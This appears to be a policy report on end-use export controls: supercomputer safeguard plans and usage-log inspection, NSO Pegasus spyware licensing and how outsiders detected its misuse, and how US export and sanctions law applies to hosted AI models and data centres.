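Checks pose little direct risk to a smuggler. If officials caught half of the diversions they checked, random checks would have about a 0.3 percent chance of exposing the company with 100 shipments to China. A smuggler who cared only about money would stop diverting goods only if getting caught cost him about 290 times his profit on all 100 shipments.

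Most diverters face a higher risk than that, because officials choose which checks to make and also rely on informants, intelligence and company records. The Justice Department charged 417 people under the Arms Export Control Act from fiscal 2013 to 2021. The State Department reached 16 civil settlements over the same period, with penalties totalling $145.7 million. The threat of charges or penalties matters most to people and companies within reach of American courts. A foreign buyer with no American assets may fear little more than losing its supplier, and it can sometimes avoid that by setting up a new company.

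Some indirect evidence suggests that smugglers take inspections seriously. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, the conspirators paid for dummy servers only because they expected inspectors, though the prospect of a visit did not make them give up.

Deterrence is also easy to confuse with prevention. In fiscal 2019, unfavorable results led State to recommend refusing or returning more than 130 licence applications, or removing a party from them. Some of those applications may have been honest. State can count the sales it interrupted, but not the buyers who never applied or who bought from another country after hearing about Blue Lantern.

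BIS could measure deterrence directly with an experiment. It could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of importers that it would visit them within the year, say nothing to the rest, and then visit both halves. Economists working with Denmark's tax authority ran a similar experiment, in which taxpayers who received letters warning of an audit went on to declare more income than those who received no letter.

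The result for Danish taxpayers might not carry over to arms trafficking. Most Danish taxpayers have jobs and homes they don't want to lose, while a front company in Hong Kong may consist of a rented mailbox. A warned importer might also spend the year preparing a better deception, so BIS would have to inspect carefully enough to tell whether the importer was complying or hiding violations.

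## Supercomputer safeguard plans and the inspection of usage logs

A supercomputer, one of the fastest computers of its day, can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion, and it looks the same doing either. In the 1980s the US government began letting some foreign buyers have one only if they accepted safeguards on its use. These developed into security safeguard plans, which specify who may use the machine, what they may run on it, and what records they must keep. Unlike the officer in the pump factory, an inspector with a safeguard plan could in principle review two years of a machine's work.

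### A weather computer for Delhi

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy supercomputers from Cray Research, a Minnesota company, and said it needed them to predict the monsoon. Some Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, negotiators tentatively agreed on safeguards for one $15 million machine after a year of deadlock. President Reagan confirmed in a March 1987 letter to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the United States would agree to the sale "contingent on an appropriate safeguards agreement", which officials had negotiated in New Delhi the previous December (National Security Archive, 1987).

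Washington also limited the hardware. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that India had wanted a two-processor model, the XMP-24, but settled for a less advanced one. An Indian minister told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1987), that this smaller model, the XMP-14, used identical processors and the same technology. It could therefore presumably run many of the same calculations more slowly, so Washington still needed to monitor how India used it.

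It is less clear who monitored the computers. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that the machine at Delhi's weather forecasting centre was under direct US security until 1994. This is a magazine account, not a record from either government, and "security" could mean anything from a guard at the door to an expert reading programs. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, Cray said its own staff would have access to another of its computers, which several Israeli universities were to share. Cray's engineers would have understood the machine better than most government inspectors, but they worked for a company that wanted to sell more computers.

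There is some evidence that the safeguards in Delhi kept people out. In a press article reproduced in *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021), Cray officials pointed to complaints in Indian newspapers that "American highhandedness" had stopped aeronautical engineers from using the weather service's computer. But noticing a missile calculation submitted by an approved meteorologist would have been much harder than turning away people who said they were aeronautical engineers. Neither government appears to have published inspection reports from Delhi, so it isn't known whether the monitors could have detected such a calculation or ever had to.

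### What the buyer promised

BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out the standard plan the agency later used for riskier countries. The buyer promised to use the computer only for activities BIS had approved. The plan specifically banned work on nuclear explosives, on missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and on chemical or biological weapons plants. The buyer also could not move, resell or upgrade the computer without permission.

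Most of the other clauses were about access:

- The buyer had to keep the computer in a secure building, with round-the-clock security monitoring.
- Security staff had to decide whether each user was acceptable, issue passwords, and change them often and at unpredictable times.
- Nobody could run programs on the computer from elsewhere unless BIS had authorized it. If BIS did, the buyer had to keep a record of every remote user.
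- Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria needed US permission to use it at all.

The plan defined "computational access" as the ability to create, load or run a program. A bank clerk who only entered transactions into an approved program did not have it. The distinction made sense for banks but would be hard to apply to a hosted AI model, because users who only type requests may still get the model to write and run a program.

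The remaining clauses let others see how the buyer used the computer. Security staff had to inspect programs as necessary and remove any that broke the licence conditions. They also had to check the usage logs and keep them for at least two years. US officials could inspect the site at short notice, analyze any software run on the computer, compare the logs with the approved uses, and check that each user was acceptable.

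The plan had two weaknesses. First, the buyer signed it, so the security staff would normally have been the buyer's own employees, and at a weapons laboratory they would have had to report their employer. Second, most commercial buyers only had to sign a certification. BIS could ask for more if a buyer seemed risky, but a front company that passed for an ordinary business would have needed only the certification.

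As of August 2026, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* of the Export Administration Regulations still requires a safeguard plan signed by the end user with every application to export a high-performance computer to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or a group of countries called Computer Tier 3. The requirement also applies to parts for upgrading computers already in those countries. The supplement's next paragraphs, on AI chips, require a purchase order and a figure for the chips' total processing performance.

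### Leaving the judgement to exporters

The government measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In January 1996 it raised the limits above which exporters needed a licence and divided the world into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 countries that worried officials for military or proliferation reasons, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there without a licence, but they needed one to sell anything above 2,000 MTOPS to military or weapons-related buyers.

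Between those two limits, the exporter decided whether the buyer was civilian or military. GAO found that the number of licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. Industry and government officials told the auditors that companies often lacked the information to tell civilian from military buyers, especially in China. Some exporters did not know who the buyer was, and one gave the end use of several computers as "resale."

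Fewer licences also meant fewer safeguard plans. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a Cray that US reviewers had voted against because, as a Cray official put it, the machine "was going into a black hole." The site was off limits to Americans, so none would be able to look at the machine. After the rules changed, computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan, so the government could approve the sale.

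### Sales to Russian and Chinese weapons institutes

The United States had refused several times to let Russia buy computers for nuclear-related work. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that Russia then got 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. GAO puts the number at 17. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 counts of breaking export laws and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

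Another American company, Silicon Graphics, sold to Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's other main nuclear weapons laboratory. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* to Congress argues that the company broke the law because it was responsible for making sure its customer qualified for the licence exception. The company also acknowledged selling a more powerful computer to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which, despite its civilian-sounding name, helps develop China's long-range missiles, according to the testimony.

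In 1997, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research centre run by the Chinese army.

Inspections apparently exposed none of these sales. Russia's atomic energy minister spoke so freely about his new computers that Senator Thad Cochran later said the minister had "almost gloated", according to the record of a 1998 hearing, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). If the minister had said less, the computers might have stayed secret for much longer. A US government review reportedly found the Sun computer. A visit could not have found it, because China did not allow post-shipment verifications at the time.

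The Sun machine was back in the United States by the end of November 1997. The US government also demanded the return of the IBM machines, but after two years of negotiation it accepted a Russian promise to move them out of the weapons laboratory and into a new commercial computing centre in the same closed town. The centre opened in October 1999.

William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the hearing that the Russian case was "an outright violation of our rules" and did not expose a gap in them. He was right about the law, but under the 1996 rules, if an exporter mistook a weapons laboratory for a civilian customer, or pretended to, no official would necessarily see the sale and object.

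### Checking every machine

In November 1997 Congress reversed part of that decision. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and five agencies then had ten days to object. If any of them objected, the exporter needed a licence. Congress also required Commerce to verify every such computer after delivery.

The advance notice changed a substantial number of sales. GAO counted 938 notifications between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies let 828 of the sales go ahead and required licence applications for 101. They approved 16 of those applications, all with safeguard plans, and denied six. Commerce returned the other 79 without a decision, which blocked the sales as proposed. Some exporters then sold the customer a slower machine that needed no licence. Nine of the 101 customers had already received high-performance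 computers when exporters could decide for themselves.

The visits were less successful. Exporters shipped 390 computers to these countries in the year after the law passed, and by 1999 Commerce had verified 104 of them.

| | Computers exported | Verified | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
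| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Other countries | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

In June 1998 China agreed to allow visits, but only for later shipments that had a Chinese end-user certificate. This ruled out 187 of the 190 unverified computers there, because 105 had arrived too early and 82 had no certificate. Commerce did not require exporters to get the certificate until 1999.

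Reinsch complained that the law made his staff visit every customer, even if the manufacturer's engineers had repaired the customer's computer two weeks earlier. He estimated that travel for 20 visits cost $30,000 to $40,000. At that rate, travel to the 96 unverified machines outside China would have cost less than $200,000. Money was therefore a smaller obstacle than getting into China, at least while exporters were shipping a few hundred machines a year.

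Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favorable. An unfinished check had found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, apparently illegally, but the results left them out because the case was still open. Counting them would give two problems among 106 machines, or about 2 percent.

As with other exports, a favorable check was only limited evidence of how the computer was used. Inspectors had to record the serial number and ask whether anyone had upgraded the computer, who could use it remotely, and whether the work matched the declared purpose. They also had to note whether security seemed "overly strict" for a commercial site. Strict security is a reasonable warning sign for a computer sold without conditions, but a buyer with a full safeguard plan had promised to keep its computer under constant watch. Most of the inspectors were embassy staff, who might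 not have had the expertise to notice an upgrade, according to GAO's witness at the hearing.

### When ordinary computers became supercomputers

At the 1998 hearing, Reinsch held up a new IBM chip smaller than his fingernail. It would soon go into workstations and servers, and it alone would exceed 2,000 MTOPS, the level at which the government began checking exports to Tier 3 countries. Officials repeatedly raised the licensing limit to keep up with faster chips.

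| Year of change | Licence needed above this speed for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. Reinsch told the senators that chips doubled in speed every 18 months, which would have made them only about a hundred times faster over that period. Much of the rest of the increase came from putting many chips in one machine. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that a popular type of server with 32 processors reached 190,000 MTOPS by 2002.

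Buyers could also build their own supercomputers by linking ordinary computers in a cluster, so that each worked on part of a problem. If every machine was below the limit, no exporter needed a licence and nobody asked for a safeguard plan. The standard plan forbade buyers to combine or upgrade computers without permission, but it bound only buyers who had signed it. Clustering had limits in 1998 because the computers had to wait for one another's results. A House committee nevertheless reported in 1999 that Chinese users were already clustering computers.

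When they relaxed the controls, officials relied on a 1995 Stanford University study, which concluded that slower high-performance computers were, or soon would be, "uncontrollable." GAO found no data to support this conclusion. The study's definition of "uncontrollable" depended partly on how much the government and industry were willing to spend on control, and GAO's witness agreed that this would make any computer uncontrollable if nobody wanted to pay. GAO also found in 1998 that Tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American suppliers without restrictions.

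The study was still right about the direction of the market. It projected that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997, and by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Inspectors could not have visited every office that bought one. In January 2002 they already had a backlog of about 700 checks, some of them on machines no longer fast enough to fall under export controls.

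The United States could lift a limit on computer exports within a few years, even though the customer had not necessarily become safer. Business Standard reports that a US limit on the speed of exported computers made Cray abandon a sale to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in 1991. Washington lifted the limit two years later because similar computers were by then on the open market. In 1996 another American company shipped a supercomputer to the institute, which The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998) calls "a key missile research site."

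A computer's speed was also a poor measure of the danger it posed. Reinsch said that someone could design a nuclear weapon on an office PC. A 1998 Energy Department study found that PCs were good enough for the simple designs a new nuclear state could build, but that faster computers would help China considerably, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. China had data from past tests to use in its simulations. The benefit of a faster computer therefore depended on who was using it, which a limit on speed could not take into account.

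### Could a log reveal weapons work?

The safeguard plans relied on the idea that someone reading the logs and programs could recognize forbidden work. GAO found little support for this in 1998. Officials from the Energy Department laboratories that design American nuclear weapons said it was easy to conceal how a computer was used. GAO thought that experts could verify use by examining a computer's internal data, but that this would be costly and intrusive.

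The government had negotiated unusually strong inspection rights, but Commerce was not using them. Its officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did, had made no short-notice visits, and did not monitor any computers remotely. They considered the safeguard plans ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

There seems to be no published test from these years of whether inspectors could tell weapons calculations from civilian ones by reading logs, and no known case of forbidden work being discovered through a log. This doesn't prove that inspectors couldn't have done it, since hardly anyone was looking.

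A weather centre's log might show that an approved user ran a program called FLOW3 on every processor for six hours. The log entry would be the same whether FLOW3 simulated air moving over the Himalayas or around a missile. To tell the difference, an inspector would need the program, its input data, and enough expertise to recognize what they described. A user could conceal the program's purpose by deleting the input data or giving the program a misleading name.

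Logs are more useful for checking how much a computer was used. If the centre runs two forecasts a day and each takes four hours, it needs 240 hours of computing in a 30-day month. If the log shows 330 hours, the inspector can ask about the other 90, much as UN inspectors asked Iraq about its missing growth medium. The centre might have a good explanation, such as a research project on cyclones. But a dishonest centre could alter the log, because its own staff keep it.

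The Energy Department could have tested log inspection cheaply. Its laboratories could have run a mixture of weapons and civilian programs, given the logs to inspectors who did not know which programs were which, and counted the inspectors' mistakes. This would have provided a detection probability and a false-alarm rate, neither of which anyone had for safeguard plans. An AI provider could run a similar test on its logs, which its customers can't alter.

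## Spyware export licences and the misuse they missed

Commercial spyware lets a government secretly read the messages on a person's phone, follow its location, and switch on its microphone or camera. Police can use it to find a kidnapper, but a ruling party can also use it to watch its critics. Its sellers need export licences, and their customers promise to use it only against terrorism and serious crime. Unlike the Cray in Delhi, spyware can stay connected to its seller, who might detect misuse without sending an inspector.

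### What NSO Group sells

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, the best-known spyware. In its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021*, the company said it had 60 customers in 40 countries, about half of them intelligence agencies and the rest police forces and armies.

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) describes the control the company keeps over its spyware after a sale. Each customer buys the right to monitor a limited number of phones. NSO sets up each system to match the customer's contract and export licence, and the customer can't change those settings. NSO can also shut the whole system down remotely with what it calls a "kill switch."

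NSO's spyware logs what each operator does, including which phones they target. The customer can't alter the log, which makes it better evidence than the logs supercomputer buyers kept themselves. But NSO says it can read the log only during an investigation and with the customer's permission, though it can suspend a customer that refuses to cooperate.

### The promises behind the licence

Foreign sales of Pegasus need a licence from Israel's Defense Export Controls Agency, part of the defence ministry. On December 6, 2021, the agency tightened the declaration that buyers sign, in which they now promise to use Israeli cyber systems only to investigate and prevent terrorism and serious crime. Forrester (2021) quotes an appendix which adds that criticizing the state is not an offence "in and of itself." DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021) reports that Israel can revoke the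 licence or have the system shut down if a buyer breaks the promise.

Israel was under pressure when it tightened supervision of its cyber exports. The United States had put NSO on the Entity List a month earlier. Associated Press' *Fearing misuse, Israel tightens supervision of cyber exports* notes that the change came days after news that someone had used NSO's spyware to hack 11 US State Department employees. According to the Jerusalem Post, a leak less than two weeks before the change had revealed that the ministry had drastically cut its list of eligible countries.

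The new wording makes it harder for a government to claim it honestly mistook a hostile newspaper for a terrorist group, but the government can still accuse the editor of something else. As with Burkina Faso's certificate for Ukrainian weapons, the party making the promise is the one most likely to break it.

Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it says that its cyber controls follow the arrangement's lists, according to WorldECR's *States must sign new Israeli spyware end-user declaration*. Member states added entries on "intrusion software" to the lists in 2013. The entries cover the systems that an operator uses to create, deliver and control such software, but not the copy installed on someone's phone. Governments use the entries to identify which sales to license, and each decides what to ask of the buyer.

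The European Union's catch-all rule for unlisted surveillance technology, Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821, works much like the general one in Article 4. It covers items that may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, and exporters must report any such use that their own checks reveal. The rule applies only to exports from the EU, so it did not cover Pegasus sales from Israel. It also does not apply when an EU government spies on its own citizens with software it already has.

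### What NSO counted

NSO has published some figures on how it handled reports of misuse. The 2024 figures come from a news article, *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*.

| Period | Reports of misuse | Full investigations | Customers suspended or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 2021–2023 | 39 | 19 | 6 |
| 2024 | – | 3 | 1 |

NSO depended on outsiders to alert it to possible misuse. Eleven of the 12 reports in 2020 came from outside whistleblowers, the media or campaign groups. NSO did not fully investigate seven of the 12, either because it had too little information or because the report clearly did not involve its system.

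NSO Group says that reports of misuse fell significantly in 2022 and 2023, and credits its compliance work. They may have fallen from 2021, when the company was constantly in the news, but 39 reports in three years is an average of 13 a year, slightly more than in 2020. According to The Record, NSO's January 2026 report does not give the number of customers the company refused or dropped, so the trend can't be checked further.

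In 2021 NSO Group also said that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5 percent of the times customers had used Pegasus over three years. This is a rate of complaints, and targets of good spyware don't complain because they don't notice it. If one misuse in 20 led to an allegation, up to 10 percent of all uses could have been improper.

NSO has been inconsistent about what it can see. It wrote in its 2021 report that it "has no visibility" into how customers use Pegasus. Weeks later, a law firm representing NSO told journalists that nobody had used the company's technology to monitor the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi or the family members the reporters had asked about. OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters, published the letter in *NSO Group Responds*. The two statements are compatible only if every relevant customer had let NSO read its log. Amnesty International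 had meanwhile examined the phone of Khashoggi's fiancée and found that someone had hacked it days after the murder.

A denial can also cover less than it seems to. When Human Rights Watch asked about the hacking of its employee Lama Fakih, NSO replied that it had seen no evidence that an existing customer had targeted her. Human Rights Watch (2022) pointed out that this reply does not cover former customers, whose names NSO does not publish, and that NSO's inquiries depend on its customers' cooperation.

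### What outsiders found

Outside investigators have used two main kinds of evidence. Companies such as Apple and WhatsApp look for signs of attacks on their own services and warn the people targeted. Laboratories then examine those people's phones for traces that match earlier infections. The best-known laboratories are Amnesty International's Security Lab and the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab.

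WhatsApp found in 2019 that someone had used its service to target about 1,400 devices with Pegasus. AFP's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019) quotes the head of WhatsApp saying the targets included more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists. That is at least 7 percent, far above NSO's 0.5 percent. Some of the 100 may have been genuine suspects, and the attack may not have been typical of how customers used Pegasus. But WhatsApp's count is better evidence than NSO's figure, because it includes people who did not know they were targets.

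In July 2021 more than 80 journalists published the Pegasus Project, an investigation of a leaked list of over 50,000 phone numbers. *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*, by Forbidden Stories, which led the project, says that NSO's clients had selected the numbers for surveillance. Amnesty's laboratory examined 67 phones and found traces of Pegasus, or of attempts to install it, on 37. The journalists had sought out owners who seemed likely targets, so that proportion may not hold for the whole list. An NSO employee told NPR (2021) that the company had temporarily blocked several government clients within two weeks of publication.

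A more recent case shows how long misuse can stay hidden. Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist, was a member of the European Parliament and sat on its committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware. *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone infected his iPhone with Pegasus around October 21, 2022, while the committee was preparing its first draft report, and again in March 2023. NSO's deputy general counsel had testified to the committee four months before the first infection.

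Apple sent Kouloglou warnings three times, starting more than four months after the first infection, but he does not remember seeing any. He first contacted the Citizen Lab in May 2026, more than three and a half years after that infection.

Scott-Railton and colleagues could not say which government was responsible, but they found no sign that it was Greece's. An email address linked the 2022 infection to earlier attacks on Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists living in Europe, and the customer seems to have had a licence to operate in several EU countries. NSO and Israel's defence ministry presumably know which customers have such a licence, so they could narrow down the suspects much more easily than a university laboratory.

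The latest confirmed cases are in Serbia, where students have led protests against the government since late 2024. *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that twelve people contacted the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, after Apple sent them warnings in August 2026. SHARE and its partners concluded that at least 14 people had been targeted since December 2025. They confirmed Pegasus on one student's phone and a different spyware, NoviSpy, in at least two other cases, and were still examining 11 phones in September. In October, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) added the rector of the University of Belgrade, who had supported the students, to the confirmed Pegasus victims.

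Serbian authorities have denied carrying out earlier attacks of this kind, according to Associated Press' *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026). Traces on a phone can show that someone installed Pegasus and roughly when, but they rarely show who did it and never show whether a judge approved. Investigators infer misuse mostly from who the target is. This inference is strong for a member of parliament investigating spyware, but weaker for someone the police could plausibly suspect of a crime.

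Like the counts of diverted weapons from war zones, these investigations can't measure how common misuse is, because laboratories mostly examine the phones of people who received a warning or already suspected spyware. Phones also don't keep every trace of spyware, so finding none is weak evidence that the phone wasn't infected.

### What the WhatsApp case revealed

WhatsApp sued NSO in California in October 2019. NSO argued that it deserved immunity because it acted for foreign governments, but an appeals court rejected this, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains. NSO then argued that Israeli law prevented it from handing over most of the evidence WhatsApp wanted. Judge Phyllis Hamilton refused to excuse NSO on that ground in November 2023, according to Davis Polk's *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, a summary by WhatsApp's lawyers. When she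 ordered NSO to produce the source code of Pegasus, it offered a version that only Israeli citizens in Israel could view.

The most important evidence concerned who runs the software. NSO had always said that its customers operate Pegasus, but Kirchgaessner (2024), in *NSO Group's alleged operation of spyware exposes more direct link*, reported that legal documents in the case indicated that NSO itself did. WhatsApp's lawyers argued that a customer did little more than enter a phone number and wait for the data. In December 2024 Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken US computer-crime law by exceeding its authorization to use WhatsApp's servers.

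This weakens NSO's claim that, like an arms maker, it cannot see whom its customers target, but it does not prove that NSO's staff knew the targets' names. A company's system can handle every request without anyone reading the requests, and NSO had a commercial reason not to read them.

After a jury awarded damages in 2025, Judge Hamilton cut the punitive part from $167.3 million to $4 million that October and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, as CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports. NSO says it lost $57 million by dropping or suspending six customers, an average of $9.5 million each. The final judgment, about $4.4 million, was less than half that average.

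NSO was more worried about the ban than the money. The company told the court that losing access to WhatsApp could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Hamilton refused in December 2025 to suspend the ban during NSO's appeal.

Enforcing the ban has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt because a WhatsApp engineer had found 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, since spyware companies could use the explanation to avoid detection. Hamilton ruled against WhatsApp in October for lack of clear and convincing evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because it also feared exposing its methods. An AI company that accused a customer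 of misuse in court might likewise have to choose between revealing how it detects misuse and weakening or dropping its case.

### Whether a licensing state found misuse first

WhatsApp, Apple, journalists and two laboratories discovered the misuse in these cases, using evidence from servers, phones and a leaked list. None of the cases began with Israel, or any other government that licenses spyware, announcing that it had found misuse. Israel may have discovered other cases in secret. NSO says the defence ministry has refused some of its licence applications. The ministry also shortened its list of eligible countries, but it did so four months after the Pegasus Project.

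Israel says in its defence that it licenses sales only to governments, and only for fighting crime and terrorism. NSO argues that police and intelligence agencies can't tell a foreign company whom they are investigating, and that Pegasus saves lives. It quotes a Western European client who said in 2023 that the software had helped free hostages. It can also point to customers it has cut off at considerable cost.

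Secrecy is a constraint, but it doesn't justify keeping the log closed until a victim complains. NSO has begun to have some customers' operators record the legal basis for each target. Israel could make access to those records a condition of the export licence and have reviewers with security clearance check a random sample of targets against the warrants. As with the dummy servers, a sample of about 60 would probably reveal a problem that affected one target in 20.

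Such a review would not catch a government whose judges sign warrants against its critics. Some customers would also refuse the condition and buy from a country that requires less, so Israel would have to accept losing those sales.

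## Whether export law reaches AI services used from abroad

Israel licenses each foreign sale of Pegasus as an export, even though NSO can still shut the system down remotely. In the United States, by contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has held since 2009 that an American company exports nothing when a foreign customer runs a program on its computer and receives only the results. People use hosted AI models in much the same way, so the rules on licences and end use have mostly not applied to them. Officials have been trying to narrow this gap since 2024, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as though the rules already covered hosted models.

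### Nothing is shipped

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the export rules applied to cloud computing, in which customers use a provider's computers over the internet. BIS answered in January 2009 that the Export Administration Regulations do not cover supplying computing capacity, because it is a service and the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore does not have to ask about the customer's nationality. If the customer later exports the results of a calculation, the provider is not the exporter.

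The opinion left some duties in place. A provider still makes an export when it sends a customer controlled software or a manual that is not public. Americans also need a licence for any service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, even if they export nothing. But the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers ran, and this rule would rarely apply to a provider in that position unless it was deliberately avoiding the facts.

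The same opinion weakened one of the supercomputer safeguards. Exporters could send some fast computers abroad without a licence if the buyer denied access, including remote access, to Iranians and certain other foreigners. A cloud service spreads work over many machines, and the company argued that nobody could tell which user was on which machine. BIS agreed that the restriction was "impractical" for cloud services and did not apply it to them.

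The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this reasoning from raw computing power to finished programs. A foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. This was true even for a foreign government using encryption software that it might have needed a licence to download. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, wrote that the opinion completed the guidance on how companies could provide such services abroad without export authorization.

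This reasoning applies only partly to hosted AI models. A customer in Jakarta who sends questions to a model in Oregon never receives its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so the model itself has not been exported. But while the cloud customer of 2009 supplied his own program and data, an AI customer may supply only a question, and the answer could contain technical knowledge that the provider would need a licence to email to him. BIS noted in 2014 that a cloud service may involve an export of technology, but did not say in which cases.

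### Sanctions cover the service itself

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs US sanctions, which restrict services as well as goods. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* points out that a cloud provider with a user in Iran is exporting a service in violation of OFAC's rules, even if BIS sees no export of software.

SAP, a German software company, broke both sets of rules. In April 2021 it admitted to the US Justice Department that it and its partners had sent American software, upgrades and patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017. Most of these downloads went to 14 companies that SAP's sales partners knew to be Iranian fronts. These were ordinary exports because the software was sent to Iran. Cloud companies that SAP had bought also let about 2,360 people in Iran use services hosted in the United States.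 Under BIS's reasoning, the software behind those services had not been exported, but providing the services was still illegal.

SAP could have caught much of this by checking its users' network addresses. Senior executives knew that SAP was not blocking Iranian downloads by location, but they did not fix this for years. SAP reported itself, paid about $8 million to three departments and avoided prosecution.

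Sanctions are therefore a better legal model than export controls for a service used over a network, but they are much cruder. OFAC can forbid nearly all business with Iran because the United States wants little trade with it, whereas American companies have many lawful customers in China. A rule for those customers has to distinguish between users or uses, which is harder than blocking a country's network addresses.

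### Four attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. This would have reversed the 2009 position that a provider did not have to ask who its customers were. The rule was still a proposal when the Biden administration left office a year later, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind its reporting requirement for AI training.

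The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models (those with unpublished weights). A company would have needed a licence to copy such weights to a server in many countries. The rule did not restrict ordinary use of a hosted model, because a foreigner who only sent questions to the model would not have received its weights.

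The diffusion rule affected cloud providers whose customers trained their own models. If a foreign customer trained a controlled model on American computers and then took the weights abroad without a licence, the provider might have aided the violation. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, which is a traditional end-use question, although the customer had bought no goods.

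No provider ever had to ask it, because BIS announced in May 2025, the month companies were due to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Lawyers then spent over a year unsure which parts survived. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) reports that BIS had to clarify that one older requirement still applied. Sellers of advanced chips need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips unless the seller had a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company.

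When BIS dropped the diffusion rule, it also issued a policy statement on training AI models for companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Under the statement, the catch-all rule in the Johor example could require licences for companies selling chips to foreign cloud providers, Americans helping with the training, and cloud providers that began using chips they already had for a customer headquartered in one of those countries. BIS treats that change of use as an in-country transfer. The statement interpreted existing rules, so it took effect without new legislation, but it applied only to those who knew that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

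Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to an item as well as its export. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule on the subject in November 2026.

### The rule on data centres

BIS said that rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip exports. According to its press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS normally writes its own.

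The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls chips according to who will use them remotely, without redefining renting as exporting. The licence requirement covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or those headquartered in Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, and it depends on what the exporter knows. If a centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions."

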